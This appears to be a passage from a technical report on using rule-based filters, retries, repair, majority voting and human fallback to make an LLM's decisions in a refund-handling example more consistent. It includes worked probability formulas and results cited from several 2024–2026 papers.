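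Rules can also encode a written policy. In LEANGUARD, a rule can permit an action, add a requirement for it, or forbid it. An action goes ahead only if at least one permission applies, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no check fails for lack of data. Requirements can also cover the order of events. For example, the model must look up a flight booking before cancelling it.

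Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for three simulated service desks, in retail, air travel and telecoms. In tests with five models, the filter stopped 1,702 actions. Only 551 of these were malformed or called a tool the model did not have, so format rules alone would have caught at most a third. Another 572 lacked authority, usually because the customer had not confirmed the action or did not own the order or account.

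Some policies depend on facts that no database contains. *Think Before You Act* (2026) splits a policy between a Python function, which checks dates, amounts and counts, and a judge model, which answers yes-or-no questions about matters such as the user's intent. Only the function is a rule-based filter in the sense used here, because the judge's answers can vary between runs. *VeriGuard* (2025) formally verifies its policy code, which always treats the same values in the same way, but it uses a language model to extract those values, and the model may extract different ones each time.

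### Three rules for the refund request

Suppose a customer wants to return a $60 jacket 40 days after delivery because the zip sticks. The shop accepts returns within 30 days, and later ones only if the item is faulty. The table gives three rules the shop could apply to the model's record.

| Rule | A response that fails | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The decision is "approve" or "deny", and the amount is above zero only for an approval. | "Partially approve" | Whether the decision is right |
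| 2. The order belongs to the customer, and the amount does not exceed the price paid minus earlier refunds. | An approval for $80 | Anything missing from the order record, such as the state of the zip |
| 3. If delivery was more than 30 days ago, an approval must give "faulty" as its reason. | A late approval with the reason "wrong size" | Whether the jacket is in fact faulty |

Rule 3 is the only one that tests the decision against the policy. It takes the delivery date from the order record, but the reason comes from the model. The model may treat a sticking zip as a fault in one run and approve the refund, then treat it as normal wear in another and deny it. Both responses pass all three rules. If warehouse staff inspected the jacket and recorded whether it was faulty, rule 3 could use their finding instead, and a fourth rule could require approval for faulty items. Together, the two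 rules would determine the decision, but the shop would have to pay for an inspection.

### Responses to a rejected output

The most common response to a rejected output is to sample again, either silently or with an explanation of what went wrong. *Failing to Explore* (2026), which tested how well models gather information in interactive tasks, found silent retries more effective because models often repeated an invalid query after seeing the error. In LEANGUARD, Sankar and colleagues found that telling the model which rule it had broken raised task success for four of the five models but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.2% for the largest. The two findings are compatible because Sankar and colleagues did not test silent retries. They compared the explanation with a bare refusal, which also tells the model that its action failed.

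Retrying a rejected output with the same prompt draws again from the same unfiltered distribution, so the effects are easy to calculate. Telling the model why its output was rejected changes the prompt, so the next decision comes from a distribution that the shop hasn't measured.

If the shop does send explanations, they need to be complete. Verma's system returned an error after each failure, but when a fence made the record unreadable, the error listed only the fence. For 354 of 1,101 retry messages, the record inside the fence had another fault that was not listed, usually a field that was too long. Verma recommends removing the fence and testing the contents before writing the message, but did not test whether this reduces retries.

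Another option is to draw several candidates at once, discard those that fail and pick one of the rest. In *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model to turn sentences into graphs of their meaning. One method tested drew eight graphs for each sentence and kept the valid one the model had given the highest probability. The refund shop could instead take the most common decision among the valid candidates. Either way, it has to generate eight responses even when the first would have passed.

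Repair means editing the rejected response. Removing a fence is harmless because it leaves the decision unchanged, but in Verma's data this alone fixed only 48% of the fenced failures. Other repairs replace content. One of Zhang's methods cut an invalid graph back to the last point from which code could complete it, then added an ending. Every graph became valid, but with little training data, 133 of 1,132 contained invented placeholders. If the shop's code changed "partially approve" to "approve", the code would be making the decision instead of the model.

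Fixing an output's format mostly recovers unreadable answers without improving the model's judgement. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) tested whether models recognise that none of the available tools suits a task. Restricting which tokens the model could write corrected 698 outputs, but 545 of them had previously contained no readable answer.

Sankar and colleagues also tested software that repairs a rejected action by changing its details. The software searches for a similar action that the rules allow and proves that it is allowed. For example, if a customer has spent 60 of a 100-unit budget, it can reduce a proposed purchase from 70 units to 40, provided the task permits a smaller amount. It found a repair for 88 of 252 rejected actions in a replay of earlier tests, but the researchers haven't used it in a live system.

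The shop could also impose a default, such as denying any request for which no response passes. This is perfectly repeatable, but it can block a lot of legitimate work. In a second set of tests, Sankar and colleagues let models read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the models' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

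The remaining option is to abstain and pass the case to a person. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from health insurance, where a model reads a patient's notes and code checks the values it extracts. If the blood-sugar reading is outside the plausible range of 3 to 20, the case goes to a human reviewer. The shop could also let the model abstain by adding "unsure" to the permitted decisions. The model then wouldn't have to guess, but it may be unsure about the same case in some runs and confident in others.

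### Resampling with a limit, a fallback and a log

The following pseudocode allows one initial response and three silent retries, the same limit as Verma's. If all four attempts are rejected, a human reviews the case.

```
function decide(request):
    record = fetch_order_record(request)

    for attempt in 1 to 4:
        output = sample_model(request, record)
        failures = check_all_rules(output, record)
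        log(request, attempt, output, failures,
            model_version, settings, rules_version)
        if failures is empty:
            return output.decision

    log(request, "no valid output: sent to human review")
    return human_review(request)
```

The code fetches the order record once, so every attempt uses the same facts. The function `check_all_rules` should return every failure it finds, because stopping at the first would hide the others, as the fences did in Verma's data. A check that can't run because a value is missing should also count as a failure. Otherwise, an order with no delivery date could pass rule 3.

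The log includes both accepted and rejected outputs. Without the rejected ones, the shop could not later compare the raw and filtered distributions or find out which rule causes most of the rejections.

### The exit check

In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose a general design for these systems. Before the run, the operator fixes which properties of the result matter and what conditions they must satisfy. The model starts from an approved state and may work towards a result in any way, so its reasoning and intermediate steps can differ from run to run. The result takes effect only if it passes an exit check against those conditions. The model must not be able to change the conditions, and the check must come before any step the organisation can't undo, such as paying out a refund.

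The paper treats two results as equivalent if they agree on the properties that later steps use. For the refund, those are the decision and the amount, so two denials with different wording are equivalent. An approval and a denial are not equivalent, but both can pass the filter.

Mandl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their main example, a programming model has to add a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment system. One run produces a working solution and passes. A second uses an unapproved software library and fails. A third produces different code that behaves as required, and also passes. But the conditions do not specify whether account numbers in lowercase letters are valid, so one version could accept them, another could reject them, and both would pass.

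The paper treats such differences between runs as a question of robustness, not a failure of the exit check. It suggests reducing them by giving the model less freedom, moving more of the work into fixed rules, comparing several runs or adding human review. Not counting the differences as failures is reasonable for code, where many different solutions may be equally good. But for refunds, the difference between two passing results is the inconsistency the shop wants to remove.

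Mandl and colleagues recommend this design for tasks whose results are much easier to check than to produce. Code with a good set of tests meets that condition. Checking a decision about whether a sticking zip counts as a fault is about as hard as making it, and in such cases they expect the exit check to depend on human judgement. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested whether it makes accepted results more stable.

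### Why retries keep failing on the same inputs

Retrying after a rejected output helps least with the requests that fail most often. If 20% of responses fail the rules and every request is equally likely to fail, eight attempts would leave 0.2⁸, or about 0.0003%, of requests without a valid output. In practice, some requests fail far more often than others, so the actual share is higher.

Suppose 10% of requests fail 95% of the time and the rest fail 11.7% of the time. The average failure rate is still 20%, but the share without a valid output after eight attempts is:

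0.10 × 0.95⁸ + 0.90 × 0.117⁸ ≈ 0.066, or 6.6%

| Attempts | No valid output if all requests fail equally often | No valid output if failures cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 10.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 6.6% |
| 16 | practically 0 | 4.4% |

If request *i* fails with probability *fᵢ*, the share of requests still failing after *k* independent attempts is the mean of *fᵢᵏ*. This is at least the mean failure rate raised to the power *k*, and it is larger when *k* is at least 2 and the rates differ. This follows from Jensen's inequality because the curve of *fᵏ* bends upwards, so requests with high failure rates raise the mean more than those with low rates reduce it.

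This is a reason to keep the retry limit low. In the example, a request that has failed three times in a row has a 98% chance of belonging to the difficult group, and its next attempt will pass only about 6% of the time. Each valid output from that group takes an average of 20 model calls. The shop should stop retrying when the expense and delay of further calls would be worse than using the fallback. To see how strongly failures cluster, it can compare the share of requests that failed every time in its stored baseline runs with the share expected if each attempt failed independently at the average rate.

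Zhang measured this clustering on 1,132 test sentences, drawing eight samples per sentence at temperature 1. The fixed rules checked that each graph was well formed, for example that every reference pointed to something and that the graph had no loops.

| Training examples | Samples that failed | Sentences with no valid output in eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 55% | 10.2% |
| 1,256 | 33% | 2.5% |
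| 9,057 (full data) | 12% | 0.4% |

With 600 training examples, the number of sentences with no valid output was 13 times what it would be if outputs failed independently at the average rate. With the full data, the number was more than 100,000 times the expected one, although only five sentences were affected. All five also had no valid output with 600 examples. Long sentences were the most likely to fail this way. With 600 examples, 18.9% of the longest quarter had no valid output, compared with 6.2% of the shortest quarter.

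To describe this pattern, Zhang assumes that failure rates across sentences follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. The expected share of inputs that fail all *k* attempts is then:

B(*α* + *k*, *β*) / B(*α*, *β*)

Here B is the beta function. The formula equals the product of (*α* + *j*)/(*α* + *β* + *j*) for *j* from 0 to *k* − 1, where each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails after *j* failures in a row. The first factor is the average failure rate, and the factors rise towards 1 because each failure makes it more likely that the input is difficult.

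The two parameters can be calculated from the average failure rate and the correlation between two attempts at the same input, which is 1/(*α* + *β* + 1). With 600 training examples, the correlation was 0.27, so *α* is about 1.5 and *β* about 1.2. The first attempt fails 55% of the time, the second 67% if the first has failed, and the eighth 87% if the previous seven have failed. Multiplying all eight probabilities gives about an 11% chance that every attempt fails, close to the observed 10.2%. When Zhang fitted the parameters to a separate set of sentences, the formula predicted 9.3%, 2.6% and 0.4% for the three amounts of training data.

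For large *k*, the share without a valid output shrinks in proportion to *k* to the power −*β*. With a *β* of 1.2, doubling the attempts cuts the share by a little more than half. If the failure rates were all equal, doubling the attempts would square it. Zhang tested the formula only up to eight samples. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already used the beta distribution to model repeated attempts at solving problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) then showed that this slow decline depends on how many problems have a success rate close to zero.

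Zhang's model has only 0.8 billion parameters, and stronger models usually need fewer retries. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of whether models can produce random values on request, allowed up to five retries. In one group of tasks, the small model Llama-3.2-1B needed at least one retry on 68.6% of calls, and GPT-5.4 needed none. But a model's formatting habits also matter. On text and code tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed a retry on 10.9% of calls.

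Failures also clustered among the more recent models Verma tested. With up to three retries for each step, 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps of the task. Haiku 4.5 produced 24 of the 25 failed runs, and in each of them the same field exceeded its length limit on all four attempts. The other run broke a rule that the prompt did not mention.

When an input fails the same rule every time, the rule may need changing. Answers from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, often ran slightly over the limits, for example 417 to 500 characters where the rule allowed 400. Verma retested the same stored responses with higher limits, and the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. If nothing downstream depends on the 400-character limit, raising it takes less compute than retrying.

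### Having the model write the rules once

An organisation can have the model write the decision rules once, as ordinary code, instead of asking it to decide each case. The code then always gives the same decision for the same input. Trooskens and colleagues call this approach compiled AI. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write programs for 400 structured tasks that each required choosing the right function and filling in its inputs. In their checks, 384 of the programs passed, and these gave identical results on every run. When the model handled each request directly at temperature 0, 95% of its results were reproducible.

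This works less well when the input is free text or an untidy document. On 5,680 scanned invoices, code that relied only on text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. When the fixed code called a model to read the fields, it extracted 80.0% correctly, the same as the model on its own.

In the insurance example, a model extracts facts from the patient's notes, and code applies the rules to them. The code approves the drug if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or if the patient has a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and an earlier treatment has failed. Any variation now comes from the extraction. If the model extracts a failed treatment from an ambiguous note in 60% of runs, the code will approve a patient with a BMI of 32 and no diabetes in 60% of runs.

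The refund shop could use the same arrangement and ask the model only whether the zip is faulty. The code would apply the 30-day limit and calculate the amount. The jacket decision could still vary, but the shop would know that the model's answer about the zip caused the variation.

Repeatable rules may be no more accurate than the model's own decisions. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to write rules for predicting which of 4,500 company founders would succeed. One rule, for example, checks whether a founder has sold a company before. A simple statistical model combined the rules. Of the founders it picked, 37.5% had succeeded, compared with 30.0% of those picked by the older model GPT-4o. On F0.5, a score that also accounts for successful founders a method misses, the rules scored 25.0% and GPT-4o 25.7%, so the paper's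 claim to outperform GPT-4o holds only on the first measure. Even that result may be too favorable, because the researchers selected the rules using the outcomes of all 4,500 founders, including those they later used to test the combined model.

Code also repeats any mistake in the rules every time it runs. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a model to translate the policies of a simulated airline and a retailer into rules, and found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer. One rule required customers to prove their identity before any action, which blocked the lookups needed to identify them. Automatic checks repaired or removed the defective candidates, leaving ten airline rules. With these in place, the share of the model's changes to bookings and other records that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%.

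Some rules are well formed but still block legitimate work. Yu and colleagues looked for these by replaying the rules on recordings of tasks that the model had completed successfully without a filter. During development, they found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in those tasks. The shop can run the same test on its stored baseline responses before a new rule affects any customer.

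## When filtering makes decisions more consistent and when it does not

The shop can also use the stored baseline responses to calculate how a filter will affect consistency before putting it into use. For each request, the shop needs to know how often the model reaches each decision and how often outputs with that decision pass the rules.

### The filtered distribution

Let *p*(*d*) be the raw probability of decision *d*, and let *a*(*d*) be its acceptance rate, which is the share of outputs with that decision that pass. Unusable outputs count as an outcome with an acceptance rate of 0. The overall acceptance rate *A* is the sum of *p*(*d*) × *a*(*d*) over all outcomes. If the system samples until an output passes, decision *d* takes effect with probability:

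*q*(*d*) = *p*(*d*) × *a*(*d*) / *A*

The number of retries doesn't appear in this formula. For the first accepted output to arrive on attempt *k* with decision *d*, the first *k* − 1 attempts must fail and the next must reach *d* and pass, which has probability (1 − *A*)ᵏ⁻¹ × *p*(*d*) × *a*(*d*). The probability that the first accepted output arrives on attempt *k* with any decision is (1 − *A*)ᵏ⁻¹ × *A*. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels (1 − *A*)ᵏ⁻¹ and leaves *q*(*d*), so on a given request, decisions accepted on the fourth attempt have the same distribution as those accepted on the first.

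Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, state the same result for whole texts. Each valid text's new probability is its original probability divided by the total probability of all valid texts. The relative probabilities of valid texts therefore stay the same, and *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes that no other method of enforcing a constraint has this property. The average number of attempts is 1/*A*, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that no number of attempts guarantees a valid text.

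A real system stops after some number of attempts *K* and turns to its fallback. If the fallback reaches decision *d* with probability *f*(*d*), the final probability of *d* is:

[1 − (1 − *A*)ᴷ] × *q*(*d*) + (1 − *A*)ᴷ × *f*(*d*)

Both formulas assume that every attempt is an independent draw with the same prompt, so they don't cover retries that include an error message. They also don't hold at temperature 0, where a retry usually repeats the rejected text, so retrying with the same prompt is useful only at temperatures above 0.

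The formulas also don't apply to software that blocks invalid tokens while the model is writing. Suppose half of the responses to a request start from the customer's complaint, and end in "approve" 20% of the time and "partially approve" 80% of the time. The other half start from the return window and always end in "deny". If a rule forbids "partially approve", a filter with retries turns the raw probabilities of 0.1 for approval and 0.5 for denial into 17% and 83%. If the software instead blocks the word "partially", every response in the first half has to end in "approve", and the split becomes 50/50. Under the same rule, pairwise agreement is therefore 0.72 with the filter and 0.50 with blocking.

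Parys and colleagues developed a method that avoids this distortion. It records which beginnings can't lead to a valid text, removes their probability and rescales the rest, so the results follow the filtered distribution exactly. In some of their tests, which generated input files for a database program, a simpler exact method rejected more than 99% of its samples even after 1,000 attempts. The new method rejected between 70% and 95% after 100. But it has to adjust the model's token probabilities, which a shop that rents a model usually can't do.

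### Why the same rule can raise or lower agreement

The shop's format rule accepts every clear approval or denial and rejects everything else. The table applies it to two requests, with unlimited retries.

| | Approve | Deny | Unusable | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request, raw | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| First request, filtered | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Second request, raw | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
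| Second request, filtered | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

On the first request, the overall acceptance rate is 0.7, so filtering raises the probability of approval from 0.60 to 0.60/0.7 ≈ 0.857. Agreement rises from 0.60² + 0.10² + 0.30² = 0.46 to 0.857² + 0.143² ≈ 0.76, because filtering removes the unusable outputs, which were a source of disagreement, and most of the remaining outputs are approvals.

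On the second request, almost all of the raw agreement (0.64 of 0.66) comes from pairs of runs that are both unusable. In the usable runs, the model approved the refund as often as it denied it, but these runs were too rare to affect raw agreement much. After the filter removes the unusable runs, agreement is measured only on these evenly split decisions.

The filter still helps on the second request, raising the chance that two runs give the same usable decision from 2% to 50%. But the shop can't claim that the filter has made the decision consistent, because two coin tosses also match half the time.

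Let *u* be the share of unusable outputs and *r* the pairwise agreement among the usable ones. Raw agreement is *u*² + (1 − *u*)² × *r*, and filtered agreement is *r*, so filtering raises agreement only if *r* is greater than *u*/(2 − *u*). With two possible decisions, *r* is at least 0.5, so a rule that removes only unusable outputs can't lower agreement unless they make up more than two-thirds of the total. The shop can estimate *r* from its baseline by comparing only the usable responses to each request. A format filter can't raise agreement above *r*, however many retries it allows.

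The fallback matters little on the first request, where fewer than 1% of cases fail four times in a row. On the second request, 41% (0.8⁴) do. If the system denies those cases by default, the final decisions are 30% approvals and 70% denials, and agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.58, but only because the default adds denials that the model did not make. If those cases go to a person instead, the probabilities of approval, denial and review are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.41, and agreement falls to 0.34. The customer's result then also depends on how consistently the reviewers decide.

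### Disagreements that a rule cannot settle

If approvals and denials pass the filter equally often, filtering doesn't change the ratio between them, because their acceptance rates cancel when one filtered probability is divided by the other. The borderline refund from earlier, with 33% approvals and 67% denials, has a pairwise agreement of 0.56 when every response is usable. The shop could add rules about the order number, the amount and the length of the explanation, and agreement would stay at 0.56 as long as those rules rejected approvals and denials at the same rate.

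At the other extreme, a rule could reject every approval. The system would then deny the refund every time, and agreement would be 1 even if the model approved 90% of the time or chose at random. This agreement provides no evidence about the model's judgement, because whoever wrote the rule has made the decision.

Such a rule may well be correct, as when the return window has closed and a warehouse inspection has found no fault. But the code can then issue the denial directly, whereas sampling until the model outputs a denial would take an average of 1.5 calls to reach the same answer. Between these extremes, a rule that rejects a larger share of approvals than of denials changes the proportion of each, but the decisions still vary.

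### Scores near a cut-off

Some filters calculate a score and compare it with a cut-off. Suppose the model rates the jacket's fault from 0 to 10, and the shop's code approves the refund if the rating is at least 3.0. If the ratings from repeated runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, how often the runs agree on the refund depends on how far the average rating is from the cut-off.

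| Average rating | Runs that reach 3.0 | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 58% | 0.51 |
| 3.5 | 84% | 0.73 |
| 4.0 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 5.0 | over 99.9% | nearly 1 |

The ratings vary by the same amount in every row, but the decision is almost random in the first row and almost fixed in the last. Testing only clear cases would make the cut-off look reliable. The same applies to any rule that turns a varying score into a yes or no, such as one that decides which suspected malware an analyst should examine first.

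Moving the cut-off to 3.5 would make decisions more consistent for requests with an average rating of 3.1 but less consistent for those near 3.5. Averaging several ratings reduces the variation, since the standard deviation of an average of *n* independent ratings is 0.5/√*n*. With the original cut-off, raising agreement to 0.9 takes three ratings when the true average is 3.5, but 66 when it is 3.1.

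The shop could also send ratings between 2.5 and 3.5 to a person. For a request with an average of 3.1, about 67% of runs would go to review, 21% would approve and 12% would deny. Pairwise agreement over the three outcomes would still be 0.51, but the chance that one run approves and the other denies would fall from 49% to 5%. Most disagreements would be between a decision and a review, which is less serious for the customer, but staff would have to review a lot of requests.

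### Voting among the accepted outputs

Majority voting addresses the disagreement that remains among outputs that pass a format rule. The system samples several outputs and takes the most common decision. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for reasoning problems in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 responses to each question and counted the final answers, ignoring differences in reasoning. With Google's PaLM model, this raised accuracy on a test of school mathematics from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

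They repeated the procedure ten times, and the standard deviation of the scores was at most 0.5 percentage points on every task. Those scores are averages over many questions, but for a two-way decision on a single request, a short formula gives the effect of voting. If a share *q* of accepted outputs favors one decision, the chance that it wins a majority of five independent votes is:

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵

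The three terms are the chances of winning by 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0.

| Share of accepted outputs with the more common decision | Agreement with one vote | Chance that this decision wins five votes | Agreement with five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.857 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

On the first request in the earlier example, filtering raises agreement from 0.46 to 0.76, and five accepted votes raise it to 0.95. Voting does not help on the second request, because its decisions are evenly split and either one is equally likely to win with any odd number of votes. When the split is close to even, agreement improves only slowly as votes are added. The more common decision needs about 21 votes to win 95% of the time when its share is 0.67, and about 270 when its share is 0.55.

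Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 samples give most of the improvement in accuracy. They also found that answers were more often right when more samples agreed, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. The shop could therefore send any 3–2 vote to a person. This would catch 62.5% of votes on an evenly split request, but only 15% of those on the request with a share of 0.857. The other 37.5% of votes on the evenly split request would be 4–1 or 5–0, which would look decisive even though half would be approvals and half denials.

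Collecting five accepted votes on the first request takes an average of 7.1 model calls, because 30% of the outputs fail. The shop can reduce the average to 4.9 calls by stopping once three votes match, since the remaining votes can't change the result. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) gives the general rule. If no new answer can appear, the vote is settled once the leader is ahead of every rival by at least the number of calls remaining, plus one if the rival would win a tie. With a limit of 16 calls, stopping at that point saved 28% to 30% of calls in replays of stored responses, without changing any final answer.

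### What filtering before the vote adds

Filtering can also change which answer is chosen. Li and Li asked a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to sort lists of 16 words. They gave it each list 16 times, shuffling the words each time, and took the most common answer. Their filter accepted only answers that contained exactly the right words, each the right number of times, but it did not check the order. Rejected answers still counted toward the 16 calls, and if none passed, Li and Li used the most common unfiltered answer. On 384 lists, the filter raised accuracy from 74.2% to 92.2%, correcting 69 results and making none worse.

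Li and Li prove that the filter could not have made any of the results worse. A correctly sorted list always contains the right words, so the filter never removes a vote for the correct answer, while wrong answers can only lose votes. The guarantee doesn't hold for rules that sometimes reject a correct answer. For example, the shop's third rule rejects a late approval unless it gives "faulty" as the reason. If the model correctly approves the refund but writes "zip sticks" as the reason, the rule removes a correct vote.

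Filters that discard unusual responses carry the same risk, because an unusual response may be a correct one reached by different reasoning. In *Semantic Self-Consistency*, Knappe, Li and colleagues (2024) used a small language model to turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discarded the outliers before the vote. On a set of algebra questions, average accuracy rose from 45% to between 66% and 69% for Llama 3, depending on the method, but fell from 83% to about 70% for GPT-4o mini. These figures may be unreliable, because on another test the paper gives almost exactly the same results for both models, which suggests a copying error.

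The shop should expect less from voting than these tests suggest, because the refund has only two possible decisions, so every wrong vote goes to the same one. With many possible answers, the wrong votes can be spread so thinly that a correct answer wins without a majority. Li and Li calculate an example in which 30% of outputs are correct, 10% are unusable and 60% are wrong. If all the wrong outputs give the same answer, the correct one wins a vote of 16 calls only 7.4% of the time. If they are spread evenly over 32 wrong answers, it wins 88.7% of the time.

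Filtering can also make the remaining errors more alike. In the sorting test, it removed 85% of the wrong votes, but the chance that two of the remaining wrong votes gave the same answer rose by 24 percentage points. Li and Li show how this happens with an example in which the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and three wrong answers 20%, 40% and 10% of the time. If the filter rejects the last two, the chance that two wrong votes match rises from 3/7 to 1. The correct answer still wins 65.4% of 16-call votes, up from 23.1%, because the filter has removed the most common wrong answer. Because the remaining wrong votes match more often, agreement among votes after filtering is weaker evidence that they are right.

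### When voting strengthens a wrong decision

Voting favors the more common decision, whether or not it is right. If approval is the right decision on the borderline refund, a single output is right 33% of the time, and a majority of five only 20% of the time. Liu (2026) analyses this for two-way decisions in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*. As the number of votes grows, the majority decision becomes almost certainly right on requests where a single output is right more than half the time, and almost certainly wrong where a single output is right less than half the time.

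When some requests are easy and others hard, accuracy can therefore rise with the first few votes and then fall. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found this pattern when it modelled voting both with and without a filter. It can happen, for example, when the model is right 85% of the time on half of the requests and 40% of the time on the other half.

| Votes | Average accuracy | Average pairwise agreement |
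|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 64.6% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 64.5% | 0.76 |
| 9 | 63.0% | 0.80 |
| 25 | 57.7% | 0.87 |

The first few votes correct most of the errors on the easy requests. After that, extra votes mainly make decisions on the hard ones less accurate, and average accuracy approaches 50%. Agreement rises throughout, so a shop that tracked only agreement would keep adding votes.

Liu gives a test for whether voting will improve accuracy. It uses two independent responses to each of a set of requests with known answers. Three votes are certain to be more accurate than one if pairs with exactly one correct response are more than twice as common as pairs with none. Suppose that out of 1,000 past refunds, both responses are right on 750, one is right on 180 and neither is right on 70. Three votes would help, since 180 is more than twice 70. Their accuracy would be between 85.1%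 and 91.1% by Liu's formulas, compared with 84% for a single response, before allowing for sampling error. The shop could run this test on its filtered decisions if it knows the right answers.

Voting changes little when a model already gives the same answer each time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested voting over three calls on decisions about legal documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all 12 times on each of 30 items, so voting could not change its accuracy of 83.3%. For the decision model Jev, voting changed accuracy from 80.6% to 80.2% on the same items and from 75.3% to 74.3% on another 93. The paper concludes that the repeated calls did not establish any gain in accuracy. It counts three-way ties as errors, which puts voting at a slight disadvantage.

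### Sampling more widely and then selecting

*FROST* takes the opposite approach to lowering the temperature. In this system, Bharati, Shabbir and Gao (2026) increase the variety of candidate outputs on purpose and then select one. For each question, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters writes one response at a temperature of 0.3, and a version with 7 billion parameters writes three more at 1.0. The system then scores every response on three criteria:

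- Novelty, with a weight of 0.3, measures how much its meaning differs from that of the larger model's response.
- Coherence, with a weight of 0.4, is the smaller model's judgement of whether the response is logically consistent.
- Factuality, with a weight of 0.3, is the share of its tokens that also appear in the documents supplied with the question.

A response must score at least 0.5 for coherence and 0.2 for factuality to pass. The system returns the passing response with the highest total score, or abstains if none pass. The factuality check and the cut-offs are fixed code, but a model scores coherence, so the filter is only partly rule-based.

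On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, FROST answered 70% of questions correctly. A single response from the larger model at a temperature of 0.3 scored 65%, and a majority vote over five responses scored 68%. Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 without selection scored 58%, so the extra variety lowered accuracy unless the system selected among the candidates. On two multiple-choice tests, FROST scored 74% and 62%, while voting scored 73% and 62%. FROST used 28% less computing than voting. Those tests provide no documents, so the factuality score measured overlap with the question, which is weak evidence that an answer is true.

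Selection also made the system more likely to abstain when it lacked evidence. Bharati and colleagues altered 200 HotpotQA questions so that the documents no longer contained enough evidence for an answer. FROST abstained on 34% of them, compared with 8% for the single response, but FROST still gave unsupported answers to 51%.

None of these results measures consistency. Bharati and colleagues recorded accuracy, variety among the candidates, unsupported answers, abstentions and cost, but not whether two runs on the same question gave the same answer. They also fixed the random seeds, which makes the experiment easier to reproduce but hides the variation between seeds. In everyday use, each run would generate three new high-temperature responses, and the novelty score would be higher for those that differ from the steadier response. On the most ambiguous questions, a high-temperature response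 outscored the larger model's response 23% to 34% of the time. Some of these responses may have given the same answer in different words, so the effect on the final decisions is unknown.

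## Checking whether the filter hides errors

An output that passes every rule looks trustworthy but can still be wrong, and such an error is called a false accept. A filter can also hide disagreement between runs. If the shop's staff saw the model approve a refund in one run and deny it in the next, they would know to look at the request more closely, but a system that acts on the first accepted output shows them only one decision. The shop therefore has to find out how many accepted decisions are wrong and how often repeated runs on the same request lead to different decisions.

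### How many accepted outputs are wrong

Suppose a filter passes 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and the model is right 20% of the time on a particular request. Out of 1,000 outputs, 190 of the 200 correct ones pass, as do 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so about 70% of the accepted outputs are correct (190 of 270). On a harder request, where the model is right only 2% of the time, 19 correct outputs and 98 wrong ones pass, so only about 16% of the accepted outputs are correct.

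Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If the model is right with probability *p*, and correct and wrong outputs pass with probabilities *c* and *e*, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is:

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*e*)

The filter multiplies the odds that an output is correct by *c*/*e*, which is 9.5 here. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9.5 to 4, and odds of 1 to 49 become 9.5 to 49. For the shop's format rule, *c*/*e* is close to 1 among usable outputs, because a well-formed wrong decision is as likely to pass as a well-formed right one. The accepted decisions are therefore about as accurate as the usable ones were before filtering.

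Retrying with the same prompt produces more answers, but the accepted ones are no more accurate.

| Model is right | Attempts allowed | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 1 | 19% | 8% | 73% |
| 20% of the time | 4 | 50% | 21% | 28% |
| 20% of the time | 10 | 67% | 28% | 4% |
| 2% of the time | 1 | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| 2% of the time | 4 | 6% | 33% | 61% |
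| 2% of the time | 10 | 12% | 60% | 29% |

On the harder request, a single attempt usually fails and the case goes to the fallback. With ten attempts, the system answers 71% of the time, and about five in six of those answers are wrong.

### The limits of resampling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that retrying a model until an answer passes a check has limited accuracy if the check sometimes passes wrong answers. Even with unlimited attempts, accuracy can't exceed the share of accepted answers that are correct. Many researchers in 2024 had hoped that retrying would let a weak model match a strong one.

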